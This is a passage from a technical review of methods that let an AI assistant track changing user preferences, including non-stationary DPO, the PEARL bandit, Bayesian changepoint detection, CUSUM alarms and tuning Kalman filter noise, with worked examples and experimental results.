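Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and τ sets the scale. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and makes the recorded choices as probable as it can. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, introduce non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which multiplies each comparison's term in the loss by a power of the forgetting factor:

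Loss = −(1/n) · Σ_i λ^(T − t_i − 1) · log σ(r(x_i, a_i) − r(x_i, a′_i))

The person preferred a_i to a′_i at time t_i, T is the present, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.95, a comparison from the previous step gets full weight, one from 14 steps back gets about half, and one from 100 steps back gets 0.6%.

The accompanying theory holds however the preference moves, provided the total distance it moves is limited. For a fixed total distance, the bound on lost reward shrinks with the number of comparisons n as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for standard methods when preferences don't change. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

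Son and colleagues created the drift artificially in all their experiments. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on comparisons spread over 100 time steps and tested it on preferences at step 101. In one dataset, answers to survey questions on global issues moved gradually from typical American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. In another dataset, one automatic scorer labelled the early comparisons and a different scorer labelled those after step 51, 66 or 81. NS-DPO's advantage was largest, up to 20 points, when the change was recent and the scorers disagreed on most pairs. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that ordinary DPO could learn the trend, made little difference.

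In a third dataset, the labels moved from helpfulness to safety, and the researchers set λ by a formula that uses the time of the change, giving λ = 0.77 for a change at step 80. An assistant wouldn't know when the change occurs, so these results make the method look better than it would be in practice. The surveys and the two scorers are better evidence, since λ stayed at 0.95 throughout. In a smaller simulation, accuracy stayed above 80% for every λ from 0.5 to 0.97, which suggests that the exact value is not critical. A sliding window was more sensitive to its length.

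Forgetting reduces accuracy much more when all the evidence comes from one person than when it comes from a large population. NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO in a test with 10,000 comparisons and no drift. With λ = 0.95 over 100 steps, the discounted set is about as noisy as 3,900 equally weighted comparisons, which was evidently enough. If one user makes a single pick at each of 100 steps, the same λ leaves the equivalent of 39 picks, and the typical error of an average over them rises by about 60%.

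NS-DPO also discounts every kind of evidence at the same rate, so a λ low enough to follow a changing preference will discard good evidence about the stable ones. Using a single process noise for all weights causes the same problem.

### PEARL: forgetting only where predictions fail

PEARL is a *contextual bandit*, a method that uses information about the situation to choose one option at a time and receives a reward only for that option. Here, the options are answers and the rewards are the user's ratings. An assistant that always shows concise answers can detect a fall in their ratings, but it gets no ratings for the detailed answers it could have shown. It has to explore, and it needs a measure of uncertainty to decide which answers to try.

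A small neural network with about 100,000 parameters turns each pairing of a user with an answer into a list g of 128 features, and predicts a rating μ between 0 and 1. PEARL records its evidence in a *Gram matrix*:

A = ρI + Σ g gᵀ

The sum runs over the answers shown so far, and ρ sets the starting information. The inverse, A⁻¹, serves as a Kalman filter's covariance matrix with R = 1, and the uncertainty about an answer is s = √(gᵀA⁻¹g). In the standard method, NeuralUCB, the Gram matrix accumulates evidence between rebuilds and has no way to remove any. If the user changes, the computed uncertainty stays low in the directions where the method's predictions have become wrong.

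PEARL can move the uncertainty both ways. For each question it goes through these steps:

1. *Choose.* Show the answer with the highest value of μ + c · e_u · s, where c is a constant (4 in the main test) and e_u is a running average of the recent prediction errors for user u.
2. *Shrink.* After the user's rating r arrives, reduce the uncertainty along g. This is the Kalman covariance update with no process noise.
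3. *Grow.* If the error |r − μ| is larger than e_u, and e_u is above 0.05, add η(r − μ)² · g gᵀ to A⁻¹, with η = 0.01.
4. *Cap.* Limit every eigenvalue of A⁻¹ to 1/ρ, so that no direction becomes more uncertain than it was before any evidence arrived.
5. *Update the error average.* Set e_u to 0.3 times its old value plus 0.7 times the new error.

The "grow" step is equivalent to adding process noise only along the direction of the failed prediction, so directions at right angles to g lose no evidence. With ρ = 1, a feature list of length 1, and 100 earlier ratings along the same direction, a prediction that misses by 0.5 raises the variance there from 0.0099 to 0.0124, which removes about 20 ratings' worth of evidence. After 1,000 earlier ratings, the same error would remove about 700.

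In practice the separation is less clean, because the direction corresponds to a whole answer rather than a single preference. If a long, formal answer gets a poor rating because the user no longer likes long answers, PEARL becomes less certain about length and formality in combination. The Gram matrix also affects only which answers the assistant tries. The network itself is trained by gradient descent on the most recent 2,000 ratings, so its predictions depend on a sliding window.

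The trigger is also less selective than it looks. The error average has an effective memory of only 1.4 ratings, so PEARL compares each error mainly with the previous one. Ordinary noise will often make the newer error larger, and the "grow" step ran on about 40% of interactions. A version that ran it every time scored only 0.4 points lower in the main test, where a point is 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale of users' actual ratings. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from restoring uncertainty by direction rather than from waiting for the error to rise.

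### The regret results

*Regret* is the total reward lost compared with always showing the best answer. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that if a fraction of users reverse their preferences and the model never updates, regret grows in proportion to time. They also argue that no fixed rate of exploration suits both stable and changing users, because exploring wastes answers on the stable ones and not exploring delays recovery for the others. For PEARL itself they give this bound:

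Regret ≤ Σ_stable 2ē_u · T_u + Σ_shifted O(√(d · T_u · log(T/δ))) + detection cost

In the bound, T_u is the number of answers shown to user u, ē_u is the prediction error remaining once the model has settled, d is 128, and T is the total number of answers. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The detection delay is short because the error average reaches at least half its new level after one rating, but one stray rating can raise it just as fast.

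The two researchers conclude that regret grows with the number of users who change, not with the whole population. That follows only if ē_u is close to zero, since otherwise every stable user adds to the total. The bound is also too loose to explain the experiments. With their own figures, the bound is about 215 for each changed user over 33 answers, although each answer can add at most 1 to regret.

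A simpler result also supports forgetting by direction. If preferences change along s of d directions and the model is about equally certain in all d, uniform discounting must add d/s times as much total uncertainty as discounting only the s directions to have the same effect on them. If 5 of 128 directions change, that is about 25 times as much.

### The test on 1,500 users

The main test used the PRISM alignment dataset, in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. PEARL chose among four recorded answers to each question. To simulate drift, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy trained the network on half of each user's data, then reversed some users' ratings so that the best answer became the worst. The table gives the average rating after ten passes through the data. "Greedy" is the same network with the same updates, but it always shows the answer it rates highest.

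| Users with reversed ratings | PEARL | PEARL without the "grow" step | Greedy | Never updated | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | – | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

When half the users' preferences were reversed, PEARL beat greedy selection by 4.0 points and the next-best neural bandit, PEARL without its "grow" step, by 2.5. It beat methods that forget uniformly by roughly 3 to 10 points. When no preferences changed, it trailed greedy selection by a statistically insignificant 0.3 points. Updating the network at all mattered more than any refinement. When three-quarters of users' preferences were reversed, a model that never updated did worse than random choice.

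The margin over uniform forgetting is weak evidence about an assistant with one user. A window of 1,000 picks would be generous for a single user, but the longest sliding window tested held 1,000 ratings shared among 1,500 people, less than one each. The stronger of the two discount rates had an effective memory of 100 ratings for everyone together.

The ten passes also make the results harder to apply to a live assistant, which sees most questions once. Users had about three usable interactions each, so the test repeated the same questions. On the first pass, PEARL trailed greedy selection by 1.3 points with a quarter of users reversed. It led by 0.4 points with half reversed, which was not statistically significant, and had a clear lead, of 4.7 points, only with three-quarters reversed.

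The experiment also did not test partial drift within a person. Reversing all of someone's ratings changes their taste in length, formality and accuracy together, but the argument for PEARL depends on users changing in one respect while staying the same in others. A better test would reverse one preference and check whether the assistant kept what it had learned about the rest.

### Does drift ever settle?

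Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also tested a gradual change, in which the ratings of 75% of users moved towards their opposites over three passes and then stopped changing. PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of greedy selection, but only 0.2 ahead of the version without the "grow" step. They left out drift that continues at a constant rate, calling it unrealistic because people's preferences settle after a transition.

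They offer no data for this claim. It holds for a preference that keeps moving in one direction, which would soon pass the end of any sensible scale. But preferences that alternate between familiar types, or vary around a usual level, can keep changing without any overall trend.

The omission matters because PEARL did worse than greedy selection while the ratings were still changing, scoring 0.648 against 0.664 on the first pass and 0.595 against 0.603 on the third. It was ahead by the fifth pass, after the ratings had stopped changing. An assistant that explores gives some worse answers now to learn how to give better ones later. If the preference has changed again by then, the later answers may never improve enough to make up for the earlier ones.

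## Detecting abrupt changes of preference

Forgetting removes some old evidence at every step, even when nothing has changed. If a preference stays the same for a long time and then changes abruptly, an assistant does better to use all the evidence since the last change and nothing earlier. The assistant doesn't know when that change happened, but it can infer this from the evidence.

### Run lengths

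Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, assume that each changepoint replaces the old preference with a new, independent one, which is the abrupt-reset prior described earlier. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the run length, r, the number of steps since the last changepoint.

If the assistant knew the run length, it would only need to count. Suppose the user picks the concise answer with some unknown probability, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start of a run (a uniform Beta prior). After c concise picks in a run of r, the chance that the next pick is concise is

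(c + 1) / (r + 2)

This gives 1/2 for a new run and 11/12 after ten concise picks out of ten. Since the assistant doesn't know the run length, it stores a pair of counts for every possible one, together with that run length's probability. Each new pick y_t then leads to these steps:

1. *Score.* For each run length r, use its counts to find π_r, the probability it gave to the pick.
2. *Grow.* The run may have continued: P(r_t = r + 1, y_{1:t}) = P(r_{t−1} = r, y_{1:t−1}) · π_r · (1 − H).
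3. *Reset.* Or it may have ended: P(r_t = 0, y_{1:t}) = Σ_r P(r_{t−1} = r, y_{1:t−1}) · π_r · H.
4. *Normalise.* Divide all these values by their sum.
5. *Count.* Add the pick to the counts of every run that continued, and give run length 0 empty counts.

The prediction for the next pick is an average over run lengths, weighted by their probabilities:

P(next pick concise) = Σ_r P(r_t = r | y_{1:t}) · (c_r + 1) / (r + 2)

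H is the hazard rate. A constant H of 0.02 means runs last 50 picks on average. The hazard can also depend on the run's age r, through H(r) = P_gap(r) / Σ_{g ≥ r} P_gap(g), where P_gap is the distribution of run lengths the designer expects. An age-dependent hazard would suit preferences that rarely change again within a few days.

An alarm that watches only the probability of run length 0 cannot detect a change, because with a constant hazard H that probability is always exactly H, whatever the user picks. Here r_t = 0 means that the preference changed after the latest pick, so that pick contains no evidence about the change. Evidence appears over the following picks, as probability builds up on short run lengths.

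### A worked example

For example, a user might pick ten concise answers and then start picking detailed ones. To keep the arithmetic short, we compare only two explanations: the user's preference didn't change, or it changed just before the first detailed pick.

If the preference has not changed, the ten earlier picks still count, and the successive detailed picks have probabilities 1/12, 2/13, 3/14 and 4/15. If it has changed, the counts restart and the probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. The first detailed pick is six times as probable under a change. The combined ratio is 26 after two picks, 91 after three and 273 after four. If the prior probability of a change is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, the odds after three picks are 91 to 49, a probability of 0.65.

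| Detailed picks in a row | Prior chance 10% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

If the prior chance of a change is 10%, a change becomes more likely than not after two picks. It takes three picks at 2%, four at 0.5% and six at 0.1%. Making the prior chance a hundred times smaller adds only four picks to the delay, because each pick multiplies the odds of a change.

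The full algorithm, with H = 0.02, also allows for changes at every other point. It gives probabilities of at least one change of 0.23, 0.50, 0.76 and 0.90 after one, two, three and four detailed picks. These figures are higher partly because the change may have come a little earlier or later, and partly because there was still a 7% chance of a change during the ten concise picks. The predicted chance of a concise pick falls from 90% to 76%, 57% and then 38% over the first three detailed picks, so the assistant starts leading with detailed answers after the third.

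### Pruning the list of run lengths

The list grows by one run length per pick. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the longest run lengths once their total probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001, which keeps the average computation per step roughly constant. Other versions keep only the most probable run lengths.

That second shortcut, pruning, can go badly wrong. Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026), in *Bagel*, simulated a change at step 1,500 and kept 50 candidate times. By step 2,000, some of the times discarded around step 1,600 would have been among the most probable. Their method instead merges neighbouring candidates whose estimates of the new parameters are most alike or matter least, and gives the merged times one shared estimate.

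In simulations of 1,000 points with a change in the average, pruning to 50 candidates shifted the inferred time of the change by about 104 steps from the exact answer, and merging shifted it by 2.3. For a gradual trend that changed slope, pruning shifted it by 432 steps and merging by 1.1. Bagel allows for only one change, so an assistant would have to restart it after each detection.

Neither shortcut is needed for one user's picks, because a thousand picks require only a thousand pairs of counts, which any computer can update quickly. The shortcuts matter when each run length needs its own copy of a large reward model.

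### Threshold alarms

An older approach raises an alarm when the evidence for a change passes a threshold. Its best-known form is *CUSUM* (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The designer specifies the distribution of the evidence before the change, f₀, and after it, f₁. CUSUM then adds up the log-likelihood ratios and never lets the total fall below zero:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + log(f₁(y_t) / f₀(y_t)))

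The detector raises an alarm when W_t reaches the threshold b. Because W_t cannot fall below zero, evidence against a change does not keep accumulating over a long stable period. This accumulation is what makes the static filter slow to respond.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes how statisticians judge such alarms. The *average run length* is the expected number of steps before an alarm when nothing has changed, and the *false-alarm rate* is 1 divided by that number. The *detection delay* is the number of steps between a real change and the alarm. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but lengthens the delay.

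In the running example, where picks match the preference 80% of the time, a detailed pick adds ln 4 to the total and a concise pick subtracts ln 4. CUSUM is then a counter that goes up for a detailed pick and down for a concise one. The table gives its exact performance, assuming the counter is at zero when the user switches.

| Alarm when the counter reaches | Average picks before a false alarm | False-alarm rate | Average delay in picks |
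|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 3.3% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 135 | 0.74% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 560 | 0.18% | 6.1 |
| 5 | 2,265 | 0.04% | 7.8 |

Raising the threshold by one point makes false alarms about four times rarer and adds about 1.7 picks of delay. This matches a general limit. As the permitted false-alarm rate α shrinks, the shortest achievable delay grows like |log α| / D, where D is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the change (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). Here D is 0.6 × 1.39 = 0.83. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, credits him with proving in 1971 that CUSUM reaches this limit as false alarms become rare.

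Small changes have a small D and take much longer to detect. Xie and colleagues give an example in which the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 steps late. With a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm at step 112.

CUSUM needs no hazard rate, but the designer has to know in advance what the evidence will look like after the change. It also returns only an alarm or no alarm, whereas the run-length method gives a probability, so the assistant can adjust its response to how likely a change is. *ARCADE* (2025), a method for controlling robots, treats its changepoint probability as a soft version of the likelihood-ratio test. An assistant needs a threshold to decide when to interrupt the user and ask whether they now want longer answers, but if it only chooses which answer to put first, the averaged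 prediction is enough.

### Flagging a change in reward weights

*Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* (Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that tracks its human partner's preferences and detects abrupt changes in them. The robot models the partner as an agent maximising a reward and keeps a belief over the reward's weights. It applies inverse reinforcement learning to short windows of the partner's behaviour and updates the belief with each result. The model allows the weights to drift gradually, to jump, or both. When two successive beliefs diverge sharply, the robot registers a change of intent.

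In a simulated environment, the method tracked reward weights as they changed and identified changes of intent. A robot that used it improved its team's performance. These results are encouraging evidence for inferring rewards and detecting changes together, but simulated people are usually much more consistent than real ones.

Short windows also make detection less reliable. A crude test would compare the number of concise picks in one block of five with the number in the next, and report a change if they differ by three or more. A user who switches between the blocks changes the count by three on average. The test will trigger only 68% of the time in the first block after such a switch. It will also trigger in about 4% of comparisons for a user who never changes, or once every 115 picks. The CUSUM counter with a threshold of 3 has slightly fewer false alarms and an average delay of 4.5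 picks, because it can carry weak evidence forward for as long as needed. A belief that accumulates evidence over several windows would be less affected than this crude test.

### One framework for resets, forgetting and Kalman filters

*A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) describes all the seemingly different methods so far in terms of the same five choices. Its framework, BONE, includes the three modelling choices mentioned earlier: the likelihood, an *auxiliary variable* that records what kind of change has happened, and a prior on the parameters given that variable. The other two choices are algorithmic. The designer chooses how to compute the belief about the parameters for a given value of the auxiliary variable, for instance exactly or with an extended Kalman filter, and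 how to weight the possible values of that variable. The designer can keep all of those values, the K most probable, or just one.

| Method | Auxiliary variable | Belief before the next evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Static filter | None | Unchanged |
| Kalman filter with a random walk | None | Same mean, with Q added to the variance |
| Forgetting with a leak | None | Moves part of the way back to the starting belief |
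| Run-length method | Run length | The starting belief if r = 0, otherwise the current run's belief |
| Switching among K models | The model now in force | That model's own prediction |

Another method in the framework applies exponential forgetting only when it infers a changepoint.

Duran-Martin and colleagues use the framework to design a method for preferences that both drift and jump. It keeps a single run length and computes the probability ν that the current run has continued:

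ν = (1 − H) · p(y | current run) / [(1 − H) · p(y | current run) + H · p(y | fresh start)]

Unlike Adams and MacKay, they score the latest evidence under the fresh start, so one surprising observation can lower ν immediately. If ν is above a threshold ε, the belief moves part of the way back to its starting mean θ̂₀ and variance P₀:

mean = ν · θ̂ + (1 − ν) · θ̂₀

variance = ν² · P + (1 − ν²) · P₀

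If ν is at or below ε, the belief returns to the start completely. In either case the ordinary update follows.

For the user who edits answers for level of detail, the estimate is 3 with a variance of 0.095, R is 1, and the starting belief has mean 5 and variance 4. With H = 0.01 and ε = 0.5, an edit that scores 5 gives ν = 0.97. The variance rises to 0.31, and the estimate moves to 3.5. If the edit instead scores 7, ν is 0.17, which triggers a full reset, and the estimate jumps to 6.6. The Kalman filter, with a gain of 0.095, would have moved the estimate only to 3.4.

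### What the experiments found

Duran-Martin and colleagues compared this method with three others. One adds constant process noise, like a Kalman filter. Another makes soft resets in proportion to an estimated probability of change. The third is a simplified run-length method that makes hard resets and keeps only one run length.

| Test | How the truth changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand an hour ahead, 31,912 readings | Daily cycle, then a Covid lockdown | New method had the lowest error |
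| Yes-or-no classification, 720 steps | Two weights rotated by 5° per step | New method best, and far better than hard resets |
| Yes-or-no classification | Small random steps, with a 1% chance of a jump | New method, process noise and soft resets about equal; hard resets worst |
| Choice among ten options, 10,000 steps, 100 runs | Each payoff probability took random steps of about 0.03 | Much the same pattern as with the rotating weights |

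The weak results for hard resets come partly from keeping a single run length. In the test with random steps and jumps, a version that kept more than three run lengths outperformed the new method at its best settings. In the rotating test, extra run lengths helped, but hard resets still did worse than the new method, presumably because a model of sudden changes fits steady movement poorly. The new method's main advantage is that it handles both kinds of change while storing only one belief.

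The drift prior had the wrong form for the electricity data. Before the lockdown, the hard-reset method restarted about twice a day because demand followed a regular daily cycle, and it kept discarding what it had learned about each half of the cycle. A user who wants concise answers at work and detailed ones in the evening would produce the same pattern. A hidden Markov model would handle this better because it would keep estimates of both preferences.

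Another test used a chain of joined curves and 100 simulated runs. The new method had the lowest prediction error but detected far fewer changepoints than the data contained. A method designed for joined curves came close to the true number of changes but predicted less accurately. A method that predicts well may therefore still be unable to date a change, which matters if the assistant plans to tell the user that their taste seems to have shifted.

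### What a reset throws away

People rarely change completely, so a full reset makes the assistant relearn preferences that never moved.

ARCADE makes the reset partial by using a *power prior*, which raises the likelihood of past data to a power between 0 and 1 when a change seems to have occurred. If the user has picked 80 concise answers and 20 detailed ones, a power of 0.1 gives those picks the weight of 8 and 2. The new belief still favours concise answers, but ten or so contrary picks can reverse it. Selective forgetting has a similar aim but selects what to forget by direction.

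Two systems that personalise language models keep a user's old profile when preferences change. *COPE* (2026) stores information about each user as an embedding, a list of numbers. It tested the effect of a sudden change by replacing each user with a different one partway through training and carrying the embedding over. The personalisation score dipped slightly, recovered quickly and went on rising. *SPRInG* (2026) gave its system two periods of one user's data, two of another's, and then a final period of the first user's. On 20 users' abstracts, the system's performance stayed close to that of a version given the first user's data throughout, including after the switch back to the first user. Both results suggest that keeping an old profile does little lasting harm, even when a different person takes over, but they don't establish that it is faster than starting afresh.

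The cooking robot that Ghose and colleagues built decides which past actions to keep when a person's goal changes. It tracks several subsets of the person's actions and compares each subset with known ways to make each recipe. When no subset fits any recipe, the robot infers that the goal has changed. It then searches for past actions that fit the latest action, dropping the most specialised first, because an action common to many recipes is more likely to still be useful. The test is so strict that a single mistake by the person could trigger a false alarm, but this does little harm because the robot keeps most of the relevant history.

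### When an outlier looks like a change

A hard reset makes the estimate worse when the evidence that triggered it was a fluke. In the earlier example, one edit with a score of 7 moved the estimate from 3 to 6.6. If that edit had been a long passage the user pasted in by mistake, the assistant would have discarded all the earlier evidence about their preference.

The same can happen with simple picks. Suppose a user has chosen the concise answer 100 times in a row. With uniform priors, a detailed pick is then 51 times as probable after a change of preference as without one, so a single detailed pick raises the probability of a change from 2% to 51%. A concise pick straight afterwards lowers it to 26%. If the record had instead contained 80 concise and 20 detailed picks, it would have taken four detailed picks in a row to raise the probability above one half. A designer can allow for misclicks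 by including the reliability of picks in the model. With reliability fixed at 80%, no single pick can multiply the odds of a change by more than four.

For evidence on a scale, Duran-Martin and colleagues reduce the weight of extreme observations. They multiply the log-likelihood of each one by

1 / (1 + d² / c²)

where d is the prediction error and c is a tolerance, which they set to 4 standard deviations. An observation 4 standard deviations out counts half as much as usual, and one 8 out counts a fifth. They tested this on data with frequent extreme values and a 1% chance of a real change per step. The ordinary run-length method reset again and again, and until the first real change it did worse than a static filter. The robust version reset less often, still adapted after the real changes, and had the lowest error over 30 runs.

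A robust filter discounts extreme observations, including the first ones after a large, real change in preference. The assistant can't tell from a single surprising edit whether the person slipped or changed their mind, so it has to wait for another edit or ask. It can also screen out some bad evidence beforehand, as Shen and colleagues do with typos and requests for clarification.

### Changes that leave no trace

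Some changes are impossible to detect by watching. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study robots with a weakened motor that the current task never uses. They call a change *dormant* if the damaged robot and the healthy one would produce the same distribution of observations. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for every observation, so passive data never changes the odds that the robot is damaged.

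A preference can also change without affecting the choices the filter observes. Suppose a user becomes more worried about their health and starts to want more cautious medical answers, but spends the next three months asking about recipes. Their picks are equally likely whether or not the preference changed. An assistant can itself hide a change if it always shows two concise answers, because the user then has no way to reveal a new taste for detail.

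The predict step still makes the assistant less sure of the preference during this silence. To learn more, the assistant has to ask a question or offer two answers that differ in the relevant respect. Nguyen and Huynh choose their robot's tests by how much each should reduce the expected risk per unit of cost.

Ghose and colleagues' robot learns about a person's goal without asking. It does the tasks that many recipes share and leaves the more distinctive ones to the person, so their next action reveals more about the goal. With up to 30 recipes, the robot outperformed three other methods, including a recursive Bayesian filter that only observes the person, and it settled quickly on the new goal when the person switched.

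Nguyen and Huynh's robot has to run its tests before it learns its next task, because recovering from a fault takes time. An assistant can usually wait to run its tests until the user next asks a medical question, because how cautious the assistant should be doesn't matter before then.

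## Setting how fast the filter responds

Every filter described so far has a setting that controls how fast it responds, such as the process noise Q, the forgetting factor λ, the switch probability h or the hazard rate H. When a preference drifts gradually, a designer can calculate exactly how much setting the speed too low or too high increases the filter's error.

### The error of a fixed gain

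This case has the same editing user as the Kalman filter example, with random steps ε_t of variance Q and edit noise v_t of variance R, but the assistant moves its estimate a fixed fraction K of the way towards each score.

Let e_t = θ_t − θ̂_t be the error that remains after edit t. The gap before the edit is the old error plus the new step. The update closes a fraction K of that gap, but it also lets in a fraction K of the noise:

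e_t = (1 − K)(e_{t−1} + ε_t) − K · v_t

The old error, the step and the noise are independent, so their variances add. Once the variance of the error has settled at a constant V,

V = (1 − K)²(V + Q) + K²R

and solving for V gives

V = ((1 − K)²Q + K²R) / (K(2 − K))

The part with Q is the *lag error*, which comes from changes in the person's preferences that the estimate hasn't caught up with, and it shrinks as K grows. The part with R is the *noise error*, which comes from noise in the evidence that gets into the estimate, and it grows with K.

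To find the best gain, differentiate the equation for V with respect to K and set the slope to zero. That leaves (1 − K)(V + Q) = KR, or

K = (V + Q) / (V + Q + R)

V + Q is the variance after the predict step, so this is the steady-state Kalman gain derived earlier. With Q = 0.01 and R = 1, the gain is 0.095, and the lag error (0.045) is nearly equal to the noise error (0.050).

### What a wrong speed costs

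The table keeps the true values at Q = 0.01 and R = 1 and changes only the Q that the filter assumes.

| Assumed Q | Gain | Lag error | Noise error | True error variance | Variance the filter computes | Edits to close half of a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (100 times too small) | 0.010 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.153 | 0.016 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 22 |
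| 0.01 (correct) | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.270 | 0.011 | 0.156 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 2 |
| 1 (100 times too large) | 0.618 | 0.002 | 0.447 | 0.45 | 0.62 | under 1 |

The speed only has to be roughly right. A tenfold mistake in either direction less than doubles the error variance, and a hundredfold mistake multiplies it by about five.

Setting Q 100 times too small reduces accuracy about as much as setting it 100 times too large, but only the first mistake makes the filter overconfident. When Q is too small, the filter computes a variance of 0.01 while the real one is 0.50, and its 95% range for the preference contains the true value only 22% of the time. When Q is too large, the 95% range contains the true value 98% of the time, so the assistant is a little less confident than it could be. An assistant that checks its own variance before deciding whether to ask the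 user a question would find no reason to ask when Q is too small.

A fast filter's error variance is at most R, which it reaches when its estimate simply equals the latest edit. A slow filter's error has no such limit, because a preference that follows a random walk can drift any distance from an estimate that hardly moves.

The difference can be much larger than in the table. *Adaptive Adjustment of Noise Covariance in Kalman Filter for Dynamic State Estimation* (Akhlaghi, Zhou and Huang, 2017) simulated a vehicle and estimated its position and velocity from noisy position measurements. An assumed Q 100 times too large roughly doubled the squared error in position, from 0.051 to 0.098. An assumed Q 100 times too small raised it to 3.54, about 70 times the best value, because an error in velocity keeps adding to the error in position. A preference with a steady trend would behave the same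 way. A designer who has to guess Q is therefore safer guessing too high, which makes the filter respond faster.

Akhlaghi and colleagues also multiplied Q and R by the same factor, and the accuracy didn't change, because the gain depends only on their ratio. The scale still affects how wide the filter's uncertainty ranges are. *A Review of Innovation-Based Methods to Jointly Estimate Model and Observation Error* (Tandeo, Ailliot and colleagues, 2018) gives a simulated example with the right ratio but the wrong scale. The estimates were as accurate as with the true values, but the 95% ranges contained the truth only 36% of the time when both variances were too small, and always contained it when both were too large.

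### Choosing the speed from records

A designer with recorded edits can try several speeds and keep the one that would have predicted each next edit best. If d_t is the prediction error and S_t = P⁻_t + R is the variance the filter expected it to have, the log-likelihood of the record is

log p(y_{1:T}) = −½ Σ_t [ln(2πS_t) + d_t²/S_t]

The second term penalises a filter that is surprised too often, and the first penalises one that avoids surprise by predicting a wide range. The search needs just one loop, over the ratio Q/R:

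1. Pick a list of candidate ratios, for instance 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.
2. For each one, run the filter over the record with R = 1 and store every d_t and S_t.
3. Set R to the average of d_t²/S_t, and multiply the ratio by R to get Q.
4. Keep the ratio with the highest log-likelihood.

For picks, the score is the sum of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. The candidates can be values of h, λ or H.

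Ruling out a very wrong speed takes a shorter record than ruling out a moderately wrong one. For the editing user, once the filters have settled, a Q that is wrong by a factor of 100 loses about 0.20 of log-likelihood per edit compared with the correct Q, so the evidence against it reaches 20 to 1 after about 15 edits. A Q that is wrong by a factor of 10 loses only 0.037 per edit, so reaching 20 to 1 takes about 80 edits.

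After 50 edits, the best-fitting Q for one user is typically too high or too low by a factor of 3.5, even if R is known. Pooling users helps a lot at this stage. The designer estimates how Q varies across people, then pulls each person's estimate towards the typical value. If users usually differ from that value by a factor of 3, a user's own estimate should get 43% of the weight after 50 edits and 75% after 200, with the averaging done on a logarithmic scale.

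Piray and Daw (2020), in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*, used this kind of pooling to fit models of human learning. They tested the method on groups of 50 simulated people with 480 trials each. For a parameter that sets how quickly the assumed drift adapts, the true group average was 0.20, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.20 to 0.27. Pooling recovered the parameters fairly well, but those that govern drift were harder to estimate than the others.

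### Running several speeds at once

The designer doesn't have to commit to one speed. An assistant can run several filters side by side and weight each by how well it has been predicting. Control engineers use this method to estimate unknown forces on machines, where they face the same choice. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Variance Trade-off in Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observers*, show that a small assumed Q gives smooth but late estimates. As Q goes to infinity, the filter turns into one that ignores the drift model altogether and is unbiased but noisy. One of their remedies is a bank of *interacting* Kalman filters, which outperformed the existing single filters in their simulations. At each step the bank does the following:

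1. *Predict the weights.* The right speed may itself have changed, so the weights go through a hidden Markov model's predict step, with speeds in place of types.
2. *Mix.* Each filter starts from a blend of all the filters' estimates, weighted by how likely each was to be the right one before a move to speed j.
3. *Run.* Each filter predicts and updates with its own Q.
4. *Reweight.* Multiply each weight by the probability density that its filter gave to the new evidence, then rescale the weights to sum to 1.
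5. *Average.* The overall estimate is the weighted average of the filters' estimates.

Suppose a slow filter with Q = 0.01 and a fast one with Q = 1 both start from an estimate of 3 with a variance of 0.095, with predicted weights of 95% and 5%. If the next edit scores 4, the fast filter's weight falls slightly, to 4.5%, and the combined estimate moves to 3.1. If the edit scores 7, the fast filter's weight jumps to 54% and the combined estimate moves to 4.3. The slow filter alone would have reached only 3.4. The bank moves further because its gain rises when a score is far from the estimate.

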